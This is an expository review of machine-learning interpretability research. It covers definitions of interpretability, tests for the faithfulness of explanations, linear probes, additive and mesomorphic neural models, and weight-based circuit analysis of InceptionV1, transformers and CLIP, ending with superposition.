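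A coefficient also depends on which other inputs the model has. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton also describes a case from later work by Caruana's group, in which a model assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because doctors treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

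### The dispute over "interpretable"

Lipton's paper is mainly an attack on the way researchers use the word "interpretable". He found that papers claimed the property for their models without defining it, and that the definitions he could piece together did not agree. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. A model can be transparent in three ways:

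- A person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time (simulatability).
- Each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning on its own (decomposability).
- The training procedure is well understood, for example because it provably reaches a unique solution (algorithmic transparency).

Linear models are clearly more transparent in training than neural networks. Whether they are also easier to work through or decompose depends on the model. Nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. A linear model also loses decomposability if its inputs are complicated constructions. Lipton thinks this is common, because linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a network that takes raw ones. A reader may then have to choose between a linear model with obscure inputs and a network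 with obscure weights.

The credit network with 7,423 local linear models is simulatable for one customer but not as a whole. A person can check any one of its predictions by hand with 36 numbers, but all the local models together contain about 267,000. Whether the network counts as interpretable therefore depends on whether the definition is applied to single predictions or to the whole network.

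Lipton's distinctions are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts its candidate models by the same three properties. It limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them, which supports Lipton's view that no type of model is interpretable at every size.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also thinks that no single definition can serve every field, but she argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start, because such a model's calculation is its explanation. She objects to the common alternative of training a black box and then a second, simpler model to explain it. Nobody would need the black box if the second model matched it completely, and a second model that matches it 90%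 of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, without the user knowing which ones.

Even a second model that matches every prediction of the first can mislead, because it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She does not defend COMPAS, since a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately, and anyone can see what it takes into account.

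Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to larger improvements. The case for simple models is weaker for images, because a pixel means little on its own. Rudin concedes that deep networks have a large advantage on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, though she expects that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

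Rudin's argument about second models does not apply directly to reading a network's weights, because the weights are part of the network and cannot depend on inputs it ignores. But listing every weight does not explain the network's predictions, and any reading short enough to be useful has to leave something out, which can make it wrong.

### Tests for a reading of weights

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually arrived at its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, developers can train a second network to write explanations in the style of human ones, and the text may be convincing even though nothing ties it to the first network's calculation. The paper calls it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness,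 and says that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but checking whether it is faithful to the network requires a control. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes one for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and computes the map again. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be showing what the network has learned. For the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation that consists of the two weights passes because replacing the weights changes the explanation.

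The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Two common methods, plain and guided backpropagation, highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from a random network's. If an image has only one object, a trained and a random network may both produce its outline, so comparing their maps is a weak test of the method.

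Rudin describes a further check that demonstrations often omit, which is to compare the saliency maps for different labels. A network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. Either map might have seemed like an explanation on its own, but because the two are so similar, they cannot explain why the network chose one label over the other.

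These controls, together with the failures of the older importance scores, suggest what to demand of a reading of weights:

1. It stays the same when somebody rewrites the weights without changing any prediction, for example by reordering or rescaling ReLU units.
2. It changes when random weights replace the trained ones.
3. It differs between two targets that the network computes differently.
4. On artificial data with a known answer, it recovers that answer, even if some inputs serve only to cancel noise.
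5. It predicts what happens to the target when somebody changes an input or removes a weight, including on inputs that played no part in the reading.
6. If it is supposed to tell us about patients or rivers and not just about one network, it survives retraining from new random weights.

Garson's algorithm fails for networks with more than one target. Connection weights do not predict how changing x affects the output of the small network that computes |x|.

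### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, applying the linear standard to hidden layers. They recorded a layer's activations h in a trained network on many inputs, then fitted a linear classifier to predict a label from h, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds, a single weighted sum can extract the label from the layer. They probed the layers of two large image classifiers and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

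A successful probe does not show that any particular target uses the information. In the linear version of the two-target example, the hidden units are h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. A probe can recover x₂ exactly as (h₁ − 2h₂)/3, but target A equals 3x₁ and does not depend on x₂. The layer contains x₂ because target B depends on it. Even if the network were untrained and W were a random invertible matrix, another probe would recover x₂ just as well, so probing results need an untrained network for comparison.

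To find out whether target A uses x₂, one has to combine A's head weights, (1, 1), with the pattern for x₂ rather than a filter. The pattern is the change that x₂ causes in the layer, which is (1, −1) when x₂ rises by one. Haufe and colleagues' formula recovers this direction from the probe if the two inputs are uncorrelated. Multiplying the pattern by the head weights and adding gives the correct coefficients, 1 − 1 = 0 for head A and 1 + 2 = 3 for head B, whose weights are (1, −2). The probe's weights, (1/3, −2/3), are a filter, and the same calculation with them gives −1/3 for head A, even though A does not depend on x₂.

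Removing information from a layer carries the same risk. Suppose an analyst tests whether target A depends on x₂ by deleting the component of h along the probe's weights. This subtracts 0.6x₂ × (1, −2) from the activations. A probe along that direction no longer detects x₂, but target A changes from 3x₁ to 3x₁ + 0.6x₂, so the deletion has created a dependence that the network never had. If more nonlinear layers lie between h and the target, multiplying by head weights is no longer enough, and the analyst has to change the activations along the pattern and run the rest of the network.

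### Encoders for gene expression

Biologists have read encoders much as Hinton read his family-tree network, by looking for the largest weights attached to each hidden unit. Gene expression data, the measured activity of each gene in a sample, suit this approach because every input is a named gene and earlier experiments have linked many genes to known processes. ADAGE, which Tan, Hammond and colleagues published in 2016, is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It summarizes the gene expression of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in 50 hidden units and reconstructs every gene's activity from them. In training it has to restore the original data from deliberately corrupted copies, so it must learn which genes vary together.

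For each node, the researchers list the genes with extreme positive or negative weights and check whether genes from one known process are unusually common among them. An untrained network would rarely pass this check, since its extreme weights would fall on random genes. Passing is still only evidence that the node is a plausible summary of that process. Ablating the node would test whether the reconstruction of a particular gene depends on it.

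In an autoencoder every gene is both an input and a target, so each node has one weight from the gene and another back to it. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, the incoming weights form a filter and the outgoing ones resemble a pattern. ADAGE uses the same value for both weights, so a gene may be on a node's list because it takes part in the process, because it helps cancel unrelated variation, or both. The lists also vary between training runs, so in 2017 the group introduced a version that combines the nodes of many separately trained models.

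In 2020 Svensson and colleagues published a variational autoencoder for single cells that separates the two directions. A variational autoencoder encodes each cell as a probability distribution over a few hidden variables instead of a single point. Theirs has a deep, nonlinear encoder, but its decoder is a single matrix of weights. Apart from a final normalization, each weight measures how strongly a hidden variable raises or lowers the expression of one gene. The weights can therefore be read as patterns, however complicated the encoder is. The model reconstructs the data less accurately than one with a nonlinear decoder.

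A linear decoder explains each target in terms of the hidden variables, but it does not show which input genes gave a cell its values for those variables. The encoder computes those values, and it is still just as hard to interpret. The earlier freedom to insert a matrix and its inverse also partly returns. If the encoder can produce rotated hidden variables, a decoder rotated to match makes the same predictions with different gene lists, and only secondary features of the training favour one version over another.

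### Keeping interactions apart

Another group of designs restricts the whole route from input to target. *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, by Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), examined how shared layers mix interactions. Two inputs interact if their joint effect on the target differs from the sum of their separate effects, as in the product x₁x₂. The team trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 100 units on 30,000 examples of the target x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with each input drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. An ideal network would compute the target's two interactions in separate sets of units.

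They then traced the nonzero weights to see which inputs could reach each unit. With penalties on large weights, most units in the first hidden layer received inputs from only one interaction. In the second layer, nearly every unit that received all the inputs of one interaction also received all those of the other, at every threshold they used for treating a weight as zero. This measure may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because it counts any unit that all four inputs can reach, even one that only adds two products computed separately by earlier units. But someone reading the weights would still have to work out whether a unit was only adding the products or mixing the interactions.

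Their remedy is a network with one ordinary first layer and, above it, 20 separate blocks whose outputs the network adds up. A gate for each combination of block and input decides whether the block receives that input. If k_b is the number of inputs that block b receives, training minimizes the prediction error plus

max(largest k_b − K, 0) + λ × (average k_b over the blocks in use)

The first term penalizes any block that uses more than K inputs, where the user sets K. The second favours small blocks and shuts down unnecessary ones. Once the gates settle, they stay fixed while the remaining weights train further. The finished model is a sum of functions, each of at most K inputs, so with K = 2 a reader can see the entire model as curves and heat maps.

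On the artificial target, the method separated the two products completely and predicted about as well as an ordinary network. On real data, the K it needed varied. In predicting demand at a bicycle-sharing service, linear regression had an error of 0.78 and an unrestricted network 0.22. The method reached 0.31 with pairs of inputs and 0.24 with groups of up to four. It matched the unrestricted network at telling cats from deer in small photographs, but only with groups of up to 20 inputs. Nobody can plot a function of 20 pixel values, so that model meets the design's formal definition but is no easier to understand.

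The heat maps and curves for hospital data show both the usefulness and the limits of such a model. The model predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care within 30 days. The predicted chance dropped sharply as a patient's lowest temperature approached 40°C, and it also fell as a standard score of mortality risk rose. Tsang and colleagues found both patterns in the records, so the model had learned the data correctly, and they suggest that medical experts investigate the patterns. The explanation may be that many of the sickest patients die and so cannot be readmitted. If so, the curves would be as misleading a guide to treatment as the coefficient for asthma.

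Tsang and colleagues warn that training may settle on the wrong interactions. Even if it finds the right ones, the separate functions are not unique. Adding some function of x₁ to the curve for x₁ and subtracting it from the heat map for x₁ and x₂ changes both plots but leaves every prediction the same. Two people could therefore draw different curves for the same model unless they agreed on a rule for dividing x₁'s effect between the two plots.

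### One curve per input

Neural additive models allow no interactions at all. In 2021, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, in *Neural Additive Models*, gave every input a small network of its own and added up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a numerical target, the score is the prediction, and for a yes-or-no target a fixed function turns it into a probability. Linear regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Each f can have many layers, but it has only one input, so a plot shows everything it does. To give each curve a definite height, Agarwal and colleagues shift it so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjust β to compensate.

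Ordinary ReLU networks produced curves that were too smooth and missed sudden jumps in real data, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a hidden unit that computes f(eʷ(x − b)), where f is a capped version of ReLU. Because the weight w is an exponent, a small change in it can make the slope very steep.

They compared the models on four datasets. The first two columns give AUC, for which higher is better, and the last two give prediction errors:

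| Model | Deaths in intensive care | Card fraud | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The additive model closes most of the performance gap between linear regression and the unrestricted network, and on the two classification tasks it performs about as well as the unrestricted network. A clear gap remains on house prices, presumably because some inputs matter only in combination. The artificial target x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ is an extreme case. If its inputs are independent and centred on zero, the best additive approximation is zero everywhere, so a perfectly trained additive model would show four flat curves and explain none of the target's variation.

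The version for several targets is close to the standard arrangement of shared encoder and separate heads. Each input feeds several small networks s₁, s₂, …, which all targets share, and target t combines them with its own weights:

f_ti(x_i) = v_ti1 s_i1(x_i) + v_ti2 s_i2(x_i) + …

Each shared network receives only one input, so the weighted sum of the networks is still a single curve for each input and target. The reader can therefore skip the shared networks, as in a linear network, instead of interpreting them one by one.

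Agarwal and colleagues tested the arrangement on six artificial targets computed from three inputs. Two inputs had the same effect on every target, while the effect of the third varied. With 2,500 training examples, the shared model's average squared error was 34% lower than that of separate models. They then trained on ProPublica's records of rearrests, treating men and women as separate targets. Accuracy barely changed (the AUC for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723, well within the variation between test splits), but the curves for men and women differed. The severity of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women, and the pattern across racial groups also differed. The single-target model assigned a higher risk to Black defendants than to white or Asian ones. A user can delete the race curve from the finished model, which is easier than finding race in the weights of an ordinary network.

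Agarwal and colleagues emphasize that an additive model's curves describe its calculation exactly. But the curves are no more reliable than linear coefficients as a description of the world. If two inputs rise and fall together, the data determine little more than the sum of their curves, and different training runs can split that sum differently. Agarwal and colleagues show this by plotting the curves of many separately trained models on top of one another, so that readers can see where the curves differ.

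### A linear model for each data point

In 2024, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, tried to keep both interactions and coefficients. A deep network reads the input x, but what it puts out is a list of coefficients, w(x), and an intercept, w₀(x). The prediction is then

ŷ = w(x) · x + w₀(x)

With several classes, the network produces one such list of coefficients for each class. The contribution of input i to the prediction is w_i(x) x_i. A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients keeps the lists short. Training adjusts only the deep network, and a new case needs just one pass through it. On one dataset of about 49,000 people, this took 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for SHAP explanations of a similar network.

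The restriction lowers accuracy only slightly. Across 35 classification datasets, the method's average rank did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary network with the same structure or that of CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. It beat logistic regression and single decision trees, and on the 18 datasets with two classes it also beat neural additive models.

The explanations are less convincing than the predictions. On a benchmark of artificial data, Kadra and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 0.987 for the new method when the true relationship is linear, slightly above Kernel SHAP's 0.981. When the relationship is nonlinear, the new method scores 0.621 and Kernel SHAP 0.970. So the method's coefficients are most reliable on data for which a plain linear regression would have been enough. In a test with two interlocking half-moon shapes, the network classified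 every point correctly. But the linear model it produced for one point classified only 84% of the nearest neighbours correctly when Kadra and colleagues took ten from each class, and 77% when they took 200.

One reason is that these coefficients cannot be read like those in linear regression. If x₁ rises by one, w(x) and w₀(x) also change, so the prediction need not rise by w₁(x). The local coefficients of an ordinary ReLU network do give the true rate of change, but here many lists of coefficients produce the same prediction, and the network can use any of them. For the target x₁x₂ at the point (3, 2), the correct answer is 6. With an intercept of zero, the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1.5) all give 6. The penalty favours (2, 0), which has the smallest total and assigns the whole prediction to x₁. At (2, 3) it favours (0, 2), which assigns everything to x₂, although the target is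 symmetric in the two inputs. The deep network's hidden layers determine which list is used for every class at once, but they remain unread.

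## 2020 to 2022: reading the weights between hidden layers

The additive models and their relatives are readable because their designers restricted them before training. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead studied the individual units and weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier that was not designed to be readable. They call a set of units and the weights between them a circuit, and they claim that people can read algorithms off those weights once they know what the units at both ends respond to.

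Weights in the first layer multiply red, green and blue pixel values, so a researcher can display them as small pictures. Weights between hidden layers connect units that have no predefined meaning. A weight of 0.4 from unit 57 in one layer to unit 379 in the next could mean that fur is evidence for a dog or that a dark edge is evidence for a window.

### Giving the units names

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how the InceptionV1 team dealt with this. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. A small grid of weights, often 5 by 5, connects one unit to a unit in the next layer, with one weight for each relative position. The grid is easy to draw, but readers need labels to interpret it.

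The labels come from feature visualization. The researcher starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the activation of one unit. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation. The researcher can also do this for a weighted combination of units. Using the incoming weights of a car unit, one position at a time, produces windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The technique works less well when a position responds to several unrelated things, since a single image cannot show them all.

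The informative connection is often between units that are not in adjacent layers. In these cases, Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices of neighbouring layers, ignoring the nonlinearity between them, and call the result expanded weights. For example, one unit takes its strongest inputs from five units that separate black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The expanded weights show that, together, these connections make the unit respond to the absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field.

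Expanded weights are Olden's connection weights with a hidden unit in place of the target, and they fail in the same way. Some units in InceptionV1 respond to the boundaries of objects, where fine texture often meets a blurred background. They take input from units that respond to fine texture on one side and from units that respond to it on the opposite side. Fine texture excites a boundary unit through one group and inhibits it through the other, depending on where the texture is, so the two effects almost cancel in the expanded weights. Voss and colleagues suggest computing the largest effect that one unit can have on another, or its effect for particular images, but both require more than multiplying matrices.

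The large number of weights is another difficulty. Researchers usually look only at the largest ones, and Voss and colleagues admit that they do not know how much of the computation depends on the many small ones. They also use non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two much thinner tables. For six units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, two factors account for much of the incoming weights, one for fine texture and one for smoothness. But a factor can mix unrelated things, and factors no longer match the units to which ReLU applies. Factoring each unit's weights separately also produces a different set of factors for each unit.

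### The curve detectors

The team's most thorough example is a family of ten units in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, which differs from unit to unit. Much of their input comes from simpler curve units in the layer before. When an early unit and a later one respond most strongly to similar orientations, the grid of weights between them contains large positive values arranged along a curve, with values near zero or slightly negative around it. The later unit therefore adds up detections of short pieces of curve along the path of the whole curve. When the two units respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of each unit in the family.

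This reading depends on the ten units being curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this mainly on one unit in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves in the expected orientation. Weak activations were far more common and less clear-cut, but curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

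Curves that the team drew raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated an image, one unit in the family gradually stopped responding and the next one started. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also move the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes the unit's usual behaviour and not its response to every image.

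In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their account of InceptionV1's curve-detecting weights by building an artificial version of the network. They set every weight by hand, following the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1 without copying its values. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but most of the weight grids are rotated copies of a few patterns. On drawn curves, the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they did not handle colour and texture as well.

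The rebuilt circuit is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a weight diagram, because a wrong algorithm would probably have produced units that respond to something else. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient, but InceptionV1 may also use other mechanisms. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights into the curve units whose role they do not understand. The account also does not extend to the network's predictions for a target. The curve units feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which are still several layers away from the score for "husky" or "flute".

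Reading weights also requires knowing exactly what the network does between them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a later copy of the model, made for a different software library, handled one normalization step slightly differently, which significantly changed the model's behaviour.

### The shared layer of a transformer

Each layer of a transformer can use the output of every earlier layer, whereas a unit in InceptionV1 gets its inputs from the layer before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic based their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) on this difference. Each token in the text has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a list learned in training for each item in the vocabulary. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its inputs, then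 adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

The residual stream is thus a hidden layer shared by all the targets and all the components in between. Like the hidden units of a linear network, its positions have no individual meaning, so Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices along each route through the stream rather than interpret the stream itself. The product for any two components is a virtual weight.

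The simplest transformer has no layers between embedding and unembedding. Let e_a be the embedding of token a, and let u_t be the row of the unembedding matrix W_U that belongs to target t. If the present token is a, the score of t as the next token is

u_t · e_a

The product u_t W_E corresponds to v_t W in a linear network, with u_t as the head weights and the embedding matrix W_E as the shared layer. For each pair of tokens, the full table W_U W_E gives the amount that the current token adds to the score of the next one. In a minimal model with only these two matrices, the best possible table approximates the logarithm of how often one token follows another. The same product occurs in every larger transformer as the direct path, where it mostly covers pairs that no general rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

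An attention head adds information from earlier tokens. It has four matrices (query, key, value and output), but they affect the result only through two products. The product C = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the information comes from. If the present token is b and an earlier position j holds token a_j, the position gets the attention score e_b · C e_aj. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that position j receives a share A_j and the shares add up to one. The product B = W_O W_V determines what the head adds to the stream. In a model with one attention layer, leaving aside word order, biases and a rescaling step, the score of target t is

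u_t · e_b + A₁ (u_t · B e_a1) + A₂ (u_t · B e_a2) + …

with another such sum for each further head. Every term has a meaning in words. An entry e_b · C e_a states how strongly token b draws the head's attention to an earlier token a. An entry u_t · B e_a states how much a raises the score of t if it gets all of the attention. Together they describe patterns of the form "a … b t", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In most heads the largest entries are for copying, where an earlier token raises the score of that same token.

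The formula also predicts a mistake. Suppose one head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" after both "in" and "at", and "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". But the term u_t · B e_a doesn't contain the present token b. The head can give "keep" more of its attention after "in" than after "at", but it cannot change the ratio between the amounts "keep" adds to the scores of "mind" and "bay". So it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models' weights, but did not measure how much they reduced accuracy.

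If the attention shares are fixed at their values for one text, the scores are a linear function of the tokens. The shares have the same role as the on-off switches in a ReLU network, and they also change with the input. Each share depends on every token in the context, because softmax divides by the total. This dependence supports the claim in the title of a forum post, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge it in a note, and they compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression. The algorithm isn't mysterious, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries, and correlated tokens make the entries as hard to interpret as correlated inputs do in regression. One head may have a weight of zero because another head does the same job.

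In a model with two attention layers, a second-layer head can use what a first-layer head wrote. Elhage and colleagues found pairs in which the first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position. The second-layer head, which they call an induction head, uses this information to find earlier occurrences of the current token and make whatever followed them a more likely prediction. To check the explanation, they ran the model on random sequences of tokens, each repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right positions, even though ordinary word statistics don't help with random sequences. According to a later correction, a software error had distorted their diagram of which heads work together, and two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that covers several preceding tokens.

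### The layers they left out

Standard transformers alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are ordinary hidden layers that read from the stream and write to it. Elhage and colleagues trained their models without MLP layers. An attention layer is linear once its shares are fixed, so matrices can be multiplied through it. The smooth nonlinearity in an MLP layer, GeLU, prevents this. Bilinear layers later removed this obstacle by replacing the nonlinearity with a product of two sums.

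An MLP unit is still linear on either side of its activation function. If k is the list of weights into the unit and v the list of weights out of it, then k · e_a is how much token a excites the unit through the direct path, and u_t · v is how much the unit directly adds to the score of t when its activation rises by 1. For the last MLP layer, u_t · v covers the unit's whole effect on that score. Explaining a prediction this way also requires knowing what the unit responds to, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding units that responded to one recognizable thing. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many attention heads interact with them, so the method can explain less than the remaining third of a large model.

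### Writing the weights as lists of words

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the products to every weight matrix of the language model GPT-2 medium, including its MLP layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix E for embedding and unembedding. The dot product of a unit's outgoing weights v with each token's embedding in E gives a score for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens.

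Incoming weights take one more step. If E′ is a matrix for which EE′ is the identity, then for any state x of the residual stream

x · k = (Eᵀx) · (E′k)

The left side is a sum over positions that mean nothing by themselves, and the right side is the same sum over vocabulary items. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace E′ with Eᵀ, which makes the equation only approximate, because people read only the top entries of the list, and with the usual exact choice of E′ those entries represent the original weights poorly.

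The list for outgoing weights is easy to interpret because it gives the unit's direct effect on every target, apart from the rescaling step. It omits the unit's effects through later layers, which may be most of its effect if the unit is early in the network. Interpreting the list for incoming weights requires assuming that the vocabulary's directions still apply to the stream halfway through the model.

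Dar and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for that assumption. After they trained GPT-2 further to judge film reviews, the changes in its weights corresponded to words that express opinions about films. They also compared two copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random starting weights. When they expressed the weights in terms of the vocabulary, each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other, so the reading holds across training runs, at least at the level of whole layers. In a harder test, they translated the weights of a trained review classifier into a model that had not been trained on the task. Without further training, the result reached 70% accuracy in only 30% of cases, where guessing between positive and negative would give about 50% accuracy.

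### Singular directions

A single attention head can do several jobs, and its matrix B mixes them. Singular value decomposition divides any matrix into parts that each read one direction and write one direction:

Bx = σ₁(r₁ · x)p₁ + σ₂(r₂ · x)p₂ + …

The reading directions r are perpendicular to one another, as are the writing directions p. The singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, give the strength of each part. The decomposition uses only the product B, so it does not depend on how training divided B between W_O and W_V. It is also unique apart from signs, as long as no two singular values are equal. In 2022, Millidge and Black applied it to the weight matrices of language models and looked up the vocabulary items closest to each direction. They reported that many of the lists had a common theme.

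In March 2026 Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues applied the decomposition to CLIP in *From Weights to Concepts*. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one common space, so that a photograph of a dog is near the words "a dog". The researchers studied the last four of the image encoder's 24 layers. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has up to 64 singular directions, for a total of up to about 4,100 across the four layers. They could compare a writing direction with the embeddings of phrases from ConceptNet, a large public collection of concepts, without running the model on any images, because the encoder's final steps map the direction into the common space.

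The nearest phrases alone can mislead. If the collection contains "apple" and "red" but not "red apple", the phrase nearest to a direction that means "red apple" captures only half its meaning. Gentile and colleagues reconstruct each direction as a sum of a few phrases with positive coefficients. They add one phrase at a time, refit the coefficients, and choose the next phrase to match what remains unexplained. They also favor phrases similar to those already chosen, which makes the list more coherent but the reconstruction somewhat worse. The strongest direction of one head yields "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another yields "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", evidently the idea of a pair.

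Even 50 phrases do not reconstruct every direction completely. But when Gentile and colleagues replaced the directions of the last layer with their reconstructions, the model classified images almost as accurately as before. They also removed directions and checked the result on Waterbirds, a set of photographs that place birds against the wrong backgrounds, such as a seabird in a forest. A language model chose the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, and the team set their singular values to zero:

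| What they removed | Accuracy on all images (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| The same number of directions, chosen at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen from their activations on images | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions, chosen from the weights | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This ablation has a proper control, and it connects a reading of weights to the targets, which the curve circuit did not. However, the advantage over the method that uses activations is small, and the other edits achieved less. Boosting the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Suppressing directions for nudity and violence was meant to make the model return the harmless counterpart of an unsafe image. The share of such searches with the right text among the top ten results rose from 38.9% to 40.4%, while a model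 that other researchers had trained for this purpose reached 62.3%. The weight-based method also explains only what attention heads write, not where they attend or what the MLP layers do.

### More features than units

All these methods work best when a unit or a direction stands for one thing. Olah and colleagues had already found a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, so the unit is not responding to a property they share. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can read or adjust individually.

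Olah and colleagues also found a clue to why some units respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that responds only to cars, with windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such unit, and the weights spread the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, the mixing probably has a use. Olah and colleagues called it superposition and proposed that it saves units, because a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two seldom appear together. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

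In 2022 superposition became the leading explanation for why MLP layers are hard to interpret. Black, Millidge and colleagues presented evidence that typical units in language models are polysemantic, and *Toy Models of Superposition*, from Elhage's group, produced superposition in small artificial networks whose features were all known. Results from toy networks do not settle how large models work, and Black's group also proposed a rival description based on the flat-sided regions into which nonlinearities divide the activations. But many researchers stopped expecting individual units to have single meanings. Some tried to train networks with less superposition. *Softmax Linear Units*, a June 2022 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, used a different nonlinearity to increase the fraction of units that seem to match human concepts. Others searched for features in combinations of units.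 For instance, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found curve features in such combinations that fill some of the gaps in orientation between the ten curve detectors.

Three features in a layer of two units are enough to show what superposition does to weights. Give the features directions of length one in the plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

f₁ = (1, 0),  f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

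If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃. A target that should depend only on the first feature has the head weights f₁, and it receives

f₁ · h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

No other head weights could avoid the extra terms, because a pair of weights would have to be perpendicular to both f₂ and f₃, and only (0, 0) is.

The arrangement works if the features are rarely present together and a ReLU follows. When only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the target receives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct value of zero. When the first two are both present with strength 1, their targets each receive 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the layer's activations are all zero.

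Multiplying out the weights shows that the second feature inhibits the first target with a strength of −0.5. This is an interference weight, a by-product of fitting three features into two units. In another network, training might produce a weight of −0.5 because the inhibition is useful, as when evidence for a cat counts against a dog. A reader cannot tell the two kinds of weight apart from the number alone.

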